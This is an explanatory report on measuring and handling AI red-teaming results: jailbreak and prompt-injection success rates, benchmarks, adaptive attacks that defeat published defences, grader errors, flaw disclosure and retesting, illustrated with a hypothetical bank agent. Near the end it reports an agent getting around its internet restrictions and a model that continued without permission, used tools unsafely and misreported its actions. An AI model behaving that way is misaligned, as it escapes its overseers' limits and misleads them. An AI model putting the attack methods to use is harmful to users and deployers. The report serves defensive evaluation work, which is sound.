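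Chances seem to be uneven in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark got through after different numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is roughly right for 10 attempts but badly wrong for 100, so finding out what happens after 100 attempts requires making all 100.

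A change in settings can also change how the chances of success are spread across requests without changing the average. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, which a test of one answer per request would not have shown. It rose because a higher temperature gave more requests a small chance of success instead of none.

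### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. The success rate is 0/300, but the true chance may not be zero. To find a 95% upper bound, the team looks for the value of p at which 300 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If n independent red-team attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate per attempt is about 3/n. Even a low bound can leave substantial risk, since an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts.

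The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If the team sent 30 different requests ten times each, and every request either always works or never does, it has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

A larger problem is that the calculation covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the 300. If all 300 were in English, it gives no bound for requests in Zulu. It also can't limit the chances of an attacker who invents a new method, however many attempts with old methods have failed. This is the statistical form of Anderson's point that a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown.

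The AI security non-profit FAR.AI ran a test that shows how much depends on who chooses the attacks. As *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes, it collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts guided. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons:

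| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 failed random attacks give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the yield of such attacks. But expert guidance raised the yield from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, so a bound based on random attacks would not have predicted what experts could do with the same techniques. The experts also found nothing on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence but covers only known techniques. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor and warns that a model can meet it without being secure.

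### Attacks written for the system under test

A model can do well on a fixed test because its developer has dealt with the attacks in it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, measured how much difference new attacks make. CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent doing a user's task comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent ran on the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version.

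The strongest attack included with AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They tested the attacks on workspace tasks they had held back, so an attack couldn't succeed just because its wording fit the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that criminals could write such attacks without knowing much about the target system.

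Both tests used the same model. The 11% was a fair measure of its resistance to old attacks, but a buyer who took it as the risk of an agent being hijacked would have underestimated that risk by a factor of seven.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. On average the attacks succeeded 57% of the time, but the tasks were as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing the user's largest files for ransom. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy and very harmful. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but one success would do far more damage than many harmless emails. The bank should likewise report false refunds separately from wrong opening hours.

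When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks evidently had a very low chance or none, as in the example with p = 0.

CAISI's staff also spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly by fixing bugs in its scenarios. The same errors recur each time a benchmark is run, so its scores can be consistent but wrong.

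### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* applied the same idea to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. For most of the defences, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but they usually used a fixed collection of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

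The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they designed or revised in response to each defence. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model suggested changes. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked successful attacks by hand.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. They were of four kinds:

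- Some defences add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive search more than 95%.
- Others train the model on known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the researchers reached 96%.
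- Detectors are separate models that look for attacks. Three of the four let through more than 90%, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%.
- The last kind relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the text it read. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% when the attacker knew.

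These rates don't show what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers deliberately gave themselves a lot of computing power, and their attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a product would normally hide. They also note that the rates aren't comparable across defences, because they tested each defence on the tasks its developers had used. They still think detectors are worth having, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

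The original claims still don't hold. A reported attack success rate near zero suggests that attackers will fail, and one method that succeeds 95% of the time is enough to refute that. On a subset of the tests that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people, taken together, succeeded every time. This shows that an automated test can miss failures that people find. It doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker, because several hundred people would be expected to beat one program.

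### Defences that have done better

All 12 defences are meant either to keep the model from obeying the attacker or to detect the attack. None of them limits what the agent can do, so the results are, if anything, an argument for the strict payment system that the bank could put behind its agent.

*The Attacker Moves Second* also allows that better training could help. In image recognition, training on old attacks failed, but models became meaningfully more robust when developers searched for new attacks against the current model throughout training. The models were more robust only to the kinds of attack used in that search. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, seems to have a similar limit, since it did much worse on some of the material OpenAI had kept out of training.

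Two results from 2026 suggest that safeguards against jailbreaks have improved. Neither the bounty on Anthropic's newer classifiers nor FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced a universal jailbreak. The bounty more closely resembled an adaptive attack, since participants could study the replies and change their approach. FAR.AI used already published attack techniques, which developers may well have prepared for.

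### Why success rates from different teams seldom match

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each estimate must be accurate. To illustrate the first condition, they point out that nobody would compare the share of patients alive two years after one treatment with the share alive three years after another.

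A published study of Llama 2 reported that its jailbreak, which changes the settings that control how the model chooses words, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established method that uses gradients. The study took one answer per request for the established method. For the new one, it took eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The new method may be better, but readers can't tell from these two percentages.

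Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Researchers who announce a new jailbreak should at least show that it works better than repeating the request.

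The goals can differ too. Those 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven and not in two. In the earlier study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without any attack. A model that gives harmless dating advice would get a worse safety score than one that refuses.

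### What a grader's mistakes do to the rate

Graders make two kinds of error: they miss harmful answers and they mark harmless ones as harmful. If the true success rate is a, the grader catches a share h of the harmful answers and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless ones, then on average

reported rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. These error rates reproduce their result:

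| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that it marks as harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse, although the only difference is in the grader's mistakes. This can happen in practice. Another group of researchers found that Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that was rare in other models and that their graders often mistook for a harmful answer.

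False alarms matter more as systems improve. If the true rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones, the reported rate is about 6%. Most of the reported successes are false alarms, and halving the true rate would barely change the reported one. The bank's reviewers corrected for both kinds of error when they turned 150 marked successes into an estimate of 127. A team that knows h and f can make the same correction by solving the formula for a, but it has to measure h and f separately for each system and each type of attack.

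An automated attacker makes the problem worse because its reward comes from the grader. It may find inputs that fool the grader instead of the model, which is one reason *The Attacker Moves Second* checked its successes by hand.

### One team, two rankings

Attack success rates can mislead even if the same team tests every model. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the two tests ranked the models differently. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single messages and 73% of the time in conversation. Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often with single messages, but in conversation they succeeded only about 8%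 of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested.

Results also depended on the model's settings. In conversation, attackers succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, which is the default, and roughly half as often with it on. A ranking should therefore state the setting as well as the model's name. A buyer needs to know which test resembles the attackers they expect and whether it used the settings they will use. For the bank's chat window, the conversation test is more relevant because customers can reply to a refusal.

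### Counting the hours instead

If expert attackers break every system they try, the share of systems broken stays at 100% and can't show improvement, but the time they need can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but for biological misuse, this took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

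The time to a first success depends partly on luck. Suppose success is equally likely at every moment of a search and takes six hours on average. One search in ten would succeed within 38 minutes, and one in ten would take almost 14 hours or longer. If two models were equally hard to break and AISI had searched each of them once, the chance that the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first would be about 1 in 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the figure comes from comparing two models in one field, and AISI says that the time has increased only for certain models and kinds of request.

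Expert hours are also an imprecise measure of effort. Testers learn from each system they attack and bring better tools to the next one, so a steady number of hours could hide an improvement in the safeguards. They also automate some of their attacks, and six hours with an automated program isn't the same effort as six hours of typing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Indian Express' version of a New York Times article, describes how AISI's team, which had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, responded to a refusal with a program that sent thousands of automated prompts.

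FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. Its search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none in two other models, so it reports only that the cost is above $14,200, the amount it had spent when it published. This is the right way to report an unsuccessful search, because the team knows how much it spent but not how much more it would have needed. A red team that gives up after 100 hours should likewise report "more than 100 hours" and leave the result out of any average.

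The time or money it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't measure how hard it is to use afterward. Finding one may take a week, but if the finder posts the method online, the next person can use it in a minute. A bank worried about customers copying jailbreaks from a forum should therefore also use a benchmark to test known attacks.

### How findings become a benchmark and then age

Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest produced a large collection of working attacks on AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, the organisers selected 4,700 of them for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, or ART. On part of this set, a single attack made agents break their policies 20% to 60% of the time, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten tries. In the contest, about 3.4% of all attempts had succeeded. The benchmark rate is higher because ART consists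 of attacks that had already worked, while the contest rate includes every failed draft.

A benchmark made this way gives every later model the same test, which the contest couldn't do. But it starts to become outdated immediately, because developers can learn from its attacks and train against them. This is why GPT-5.6's perfect score against old contest attacks was weak evidence, and CAISI's result shows how much the success rates of old and new attacks can differ. As a benchmark gets older, a good score still shows that a model resists the attacks in it, but it becomes weaker evidence that the model resists new ones.

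Tests of what a model can do also become less useful over time, but for a different reason. Once the strongest models all solve a test, it can't distinguish between them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI attackers, and two OpenAI models solved it. AISI said that it "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

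### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched around the start of December 2026, combines the two approaches. Public competitions supply new attacks, and Gray Swan's researchers write benchmarks and run them on models as they come out. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data, which should slow the benchmarks' ageing.

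In the latest competition, in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. Only about a quarter of the participants broke a model at least once. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Each message counts as an attempt, so a participant whose method always breaks a model in ten messages has a success rate of 10%.

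The benchmarks use other units. For chemical weapons, the score is the chance of a break in one attempt, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For prompt injection, it is the chance of a break within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for the same Nemotron model. A reader can compare models within one benchmark but can't conclude that a model scoring 1.4% on one is safer than a model scoring 2.3% on another.

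New models may also have an advantage. If a benchmark's attacks come from earlier competitions, people wrote them against earlier models, so none were designed for a new model's own weaknesses. The competitions correct for this only when they include the new model.

Gray Swan's commercial interests also matter. It advertises Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its security platform and has raised $40 million from investors. Because it also sells defences, it can gain when a bad score alarms a customer as well as when a good one pleases a developer. It has developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, and the tracker's list of changes mentions a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company is also scoring a model that carries its own name. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nemotron's last place in prompt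 injection is mild evidence that partners don't get favourable treatment.

Keeping the items private makes it harder to allow for these interests, because outsiders can't check whether the requests are really harmful or how often the grader is wrong. The dating-app question became known only because the researchers who wrote it had published their list. Gray Swan could let an independent group rerun a random sample of its items under a confidentiality agreement, with a different grader, and publish how often the two graders disagreed for each model.

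## Reporting, repair and retesting after release

Success rates help the bank choose a model, but its engineers repair one finding at a time. Suppose that two months after launch, a tester with an ordinary chat account gets the refund agent to print a paragraph from its fine-tuning transcripts. The paragraph includes a real customer's name, phone number and overdue balance. The red team files the leak as finding 14.

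Majumdar and colleagues say an organisation should track such a finding, rank it by risk, mitigate it and check that the repair causes no new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

### From discovery to closure

A second tester tries to reproduce the finding from the first tester's notes. The paragraph appears in 9 of 50 new conversations (18%). The tester also looks for it in the transcripts, because a language model can invent a convincing customer. This check is harder for outsiders. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) couldn't see ChatGPT's training data, so in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* they compared the text they extracted from the model with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted text as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly.

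The report on finding 14 also needs the model version, the system prompt and the route the tester used to reach the model. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them that a repair requires the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The bank's app and website may use different system prompts, and an engineer who tries the attack on the wrong one could dismiss a real flaw.

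The bank judges severity by what the text reveals and how often an attacker can try. If each independent attempt has an 18% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 86% of the time. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half of the time. This threshold saves reviewers work, but the bank would reject finding 14 if it applied the same rule. The bank should also search its logs for the paragraph. If a real customer has already received it, the bank also has an incident to handle and may be legally required to report it.

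One person then becomes the owner and gets a deadline. The owner can order a temporary measure the same day, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a customer's phone number, while the engineers work on a lasting repair.

Testers who didn't write the repair try to defeat it with varied attacks before anyone closes the finding. This had not yet happened when OpenAI announced its patches after the METR and Redwood review. The testers also ask ordinary questions to check that the agent doesn't now refuse reasonable requests, such as a customer asking for the bank's own phone number. Engineers then keep the attacks as a regression test and repeat them after later changes to see whether an old fault has returned. Fifty independent runs without a leak suggest only that the attack's success rate is below about 6%, so a serious finding needs more runs.

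### Why blocking the reported attack may not be enough

The quickest repair is to reject the wording that the tester used. This table shows how many of 50 attempts might reveal a customer's details after that repair and after a more thorough one. The figures are invented:

| Attack | Before any repair | Reported wording blocked | Model retrained without personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported wording | 9 | 0 | 0 |
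| Same request, reworded | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Same request in Spanish | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| New approach, written after the repair | Not tried | 7 | 1 |

If the bank retested only the reported wording, both repairs would look perfect. The last row shows how the repairs differ, as well as one name that the removal program missed because a clerk had misspelled it.

Nasr and colleagues found that training the model behind ChatGPT to act as a chat assistant had made memorised text harder to reach without removing it. With earlier attack methods, the model seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Their new attack made the model drop its chatbot style and produce training data 150 times as often as it normally did. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200 in queries. A filter on the attack's wording would also leave the text in the weights, where a different attack could still reach it.

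### Patches and their substitutes

Microsoft's engineers could repair the FFmpeg flaw by replacing one outdated program, and had little reason to expect changes elsewhere in the product. Many weaknesses of AI models have no such patch, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so the bank has to choose among partial remedies:

| Option | For finding 14 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Remove personal details from the transcripts and repeat the fine-tuning | Details that the removal missed, and any new faults from the training |
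| Filtering | Hold back answers that match a transcript | Text that the model paraphrases or translates |
| Narrower permissions | Allow only logged-in customers, with 30 messages a day | A patient attacker, or one with many accounts |
| Withdrawal | Switch the agent off | Longer queues for the bank's clerks |
| Accepted risk | Change nothing and record why | The whole flaw |

The bank could combine several of these, keeping the filter and the message limit in place while the contractor retrains the model. Withdrawal is only quick if someone has prepared for it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep a working way to switch off, slow or suspend their models, according to a report published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

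Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations don't need to address every risk a red team identifies. The bank might reasonably tolerate a model that repeats a branch's old opening hours from a transcript. But someone should sign the decision and set a date to reconsider it, because the same weakness could cause a serious leak if the bank later adds more sensitive transcripts.

### Classes of weakness and particular attacks

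Sinha and colleagues propose treating a weakness that nobody can fully repair as a class, and each specific attack that exploits it as a separate vulnerability. Security engineers already list the two separately. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, such as buffer overflows, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each flaw in a particular product. At the bank, "the model reproduces its training data" would be a class and finding 14 an instance of it. The class stays open even after the engineers close finding 14, for as long as the bank uses a model trained on private conversations, so the next red team knows to look for more instances.

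Deciding which attacks count as one instance is harder. An automated attacker can reword finding 14 a thousand times, and a thousand separate entries would be useless to the engineers. The bank could group the versions that a single repair stops and open a new entry when an attack gets past that repair.

Even a good repair to an open-weight model may not reach the people who need it. The developer of the bank's base model can publish a corrected version but can't change copies already downloaded. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to do more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

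Someone who wants to misuse an open model can train it to stop refusing, so keeping a jailbreak secret does little to prevent misuse of the model itself. Secrecy does more to protect products built on the model, such as the bank's agent, because their attackers can't change the weights. Sinha and colleagues suggest that disclosure for open models may need more time and more participants. The bank would have to fine-tune and test the corrected version, and the developer may not know that the bank uses its model.

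### One flaw in several companies' models

Coordinated disclosure is fairly simple when only one company has to make a repair. Nasr and colleagues discovered an attack on ChatGPT that, as far as they knew, worked on no other production model they had tested. They found it on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave the company 90 days before they published. They also told the developers of the other models they had studied.

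Google later released models with the same flaw, according to Sinha and colleagues. It had been warned, since seven of the ten researchers who wrote Nasr's paper listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. It may have lacked a routine for turning published attacks, including those on competitors' models, into regression tests for its own models. A coordination centre could send such warnings, but each company would still have to act on them.

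Shayne Longpre and colleagues' 2025 plan for such a centre also includes standard reports and legal protection for researchers who follow good-faith rules. According to Majumdar and colleagues, each report under the plan would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to those relevant to them. Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", for example, and the bank could follow the name of its base model.

Longpre and others have since built part of this as FLARE-AI, a free tool they released in July 2026 that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. It has six required questions. The 12 systems in their survey had between 7 and 53 fields in total, and only 3 allowed anonymous reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to the platform of CERT/CC, a centre that already coordinates software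 disclosures. CERT/CC staff can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue a CVE number.

The tool was still a demonstration at launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. Sending reports to more organisations also increases the risk that an attack leaks before the flaw is repaired. The companies also need a common publication date. If one repairs the flaw in a week and describes it publicly, attackers can use the description against the others.

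### Bounties and legal protection

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws but restrict which flaws they can report. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers risks that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities, including text that hijacks someone's agent. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for some kinds of harm. One of these, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get five biology questions answered.

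In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to the secrecy of such programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their weapons-related bounties to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Participants who find a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model can't be sure they are allowed to warn the competitor. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign an agreement and may tell other affected companies.

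Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. A quick repair may therefore be impossible, but Google could still acknowledge a report and record it by type of problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers.

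Outside these programmes, a researcher who tests a model for harmful answers may break the developer's usage policy, and existing legal protections may not cover jailbreaks. In a neighbouring field, a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones in July 2026, on trade-secret grounds, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The 2025 proposal would protect only researchers who follow agreed rules, so a thief couldn't escape prosecution by claiming to be a researcher.

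Few figures show how many reports lead to repairs. *Disclosures*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security products, counts 156 reported vulnerabilities, of which vendors accepted 132 and confirmed fixes for 98. Some of the 34 accepted vulnerabilities without a confirmed fix may be recent. The count also doesn't show whether the fixes stop variations of the attacks.

### How soon to publish

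Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed lets criminals use it at once, possibly against several companies. But keeping it secret helps only until attackers find it themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026), part of a debate among software maintainers, quotes Clemens Lang of a Red Hat security team, who reports that independent groups using language models are finding the same flaws. Another participant in the debate called it careless to make vulnerability reports public immediately.

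Nasr's case gives both sides some support. Several people came across the underlying exploit in early August 2023, before OpenAI received the report, but they didn't realise that the output was training data. They would have learned this from full publication at that point. Independent discovery is a good reason to report quickly and keep the waiting period short, but it doesn't remove the need for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable deadline. A deadline matters most for flaws that nobody can repair, because they would otherwise stay secret indefinitely.

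### What should trigger another test

A repair that works in March can fail in June because something around it has changed:

| Change | Example at the bank | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The contractor fine-tunes a newer base model | All regression tests, followed by new attacks |
| Prompt | A manager tells the agent to be generous to loyal customers | False claims of loyalty and of missing refunds |
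| Tool | The agent can now change a customer's address | Old injections, with an address change as the goal |
| Data source | Help pages start to include customer comments | Instructions hidden in comments |
| Threat | Someone publishes a jailbreak for the base model | The jailbreak and variations on it |

The bank can run the regression tests automatically after each change and save its specialists for larger changes. It should also run the tests every month, because a supplier may update a hosted service without telling its customers.

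Majumdar and colleagues warn of model drift, a gradual decline in performance as the world departs from the conditions in the training data. If the bank changes its card fees, for example, the agent may keep giving answers based on old transcripts. The usual technical monitoring would miss this because it tracks whether the service is online and how fast it responds. Staff could check a sample of answers each week and watch the share of refunds that customers dispute. Retraining might correct the decline but could also bring back finding 14, so the engineers have to weigh the two risks.

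Too many false alarms can cause staff to miss a real attack. Suppose the agent has 10,000 conversations a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would get about 700 false alarms a week. The red team can measure the effect by adding a few staged attacks to an ordinary week and counting how many the staff investigate.

An incident drill should also test whether staff can identify the kind of failure. The team could stage 40 wrong refunds and have staff work out whether an attack, a software fault or an outdated help page caused them, since each needs a different response. The team should time detection and action separately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a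 half hours later.

### Retiring the system

When the bank retires the system, it may delete the transcripts but forget that the fine-tuned weights contain parts of them, as finding 14 showed. It therefore needs to delete every backup of the weights or protect it as it would the transcripts. Majumdar and colleagues note that organisations also have to balance destroying data against legal retention rules and the value of old records for understanding failures. The bank could keep the red-team findings with customers' details removed, and delete the conversations when the law allows.

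The red team can check the rest by trying to log in to the payment system with the agent's old credentials, follow old links to the chat and reach its servers. Testers should also look for systems that depended on the agent. For example, a nightly fraud report that used the agent's summaries might now show no suspicious refunds because it receives no data. Switching the agent off for a day before the permanent shutdown would reveal many of these dependencies while staff can still turn it back on.

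Staff who run the replacement need the old regression tests and the reasons behind them. Otherwise, someone may fine-tune the next model on the original transcripts.

### Whether findings change decisions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission, tried to use outside tools unsafely or gave an inaccurate account of its actions. The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

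The public knows little about the tests. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but press reports don't identify the evaluations or give the size of the decline. They also don't establish whether a red team searched for these failures or OpenAI found them with a fixed benchmark. Some reports mention tests by the UK's AISI, but those tests were of the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

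OpenAI's decision to shelve the model still shows that internal test results can stop a release at a large company. It was probably expensive, since OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. But it came days after OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, when outsiders were watching closely, and the same results might have had less effect under less scrutiny. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI may still train the model's base further to produce later models.

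Findings often lead to restrictions instead. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and it expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model in September with stronger protections. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

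Seemingly similar findings can also lead to opposite decisions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber tasks. According to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), the government lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the model went public even though AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks within hours. On these accounts, the government was stricter about the narrower jailbreak, so something besides the test results must have influenced at least one of the decisions.

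To make the bank's decisions easier to check, its managers could write down before each test which results would make them switch the agent off, such as any answer that contains another customer's details. If the agent is still running a week after finding 14, the bank should also record who decided to keep it on and why.
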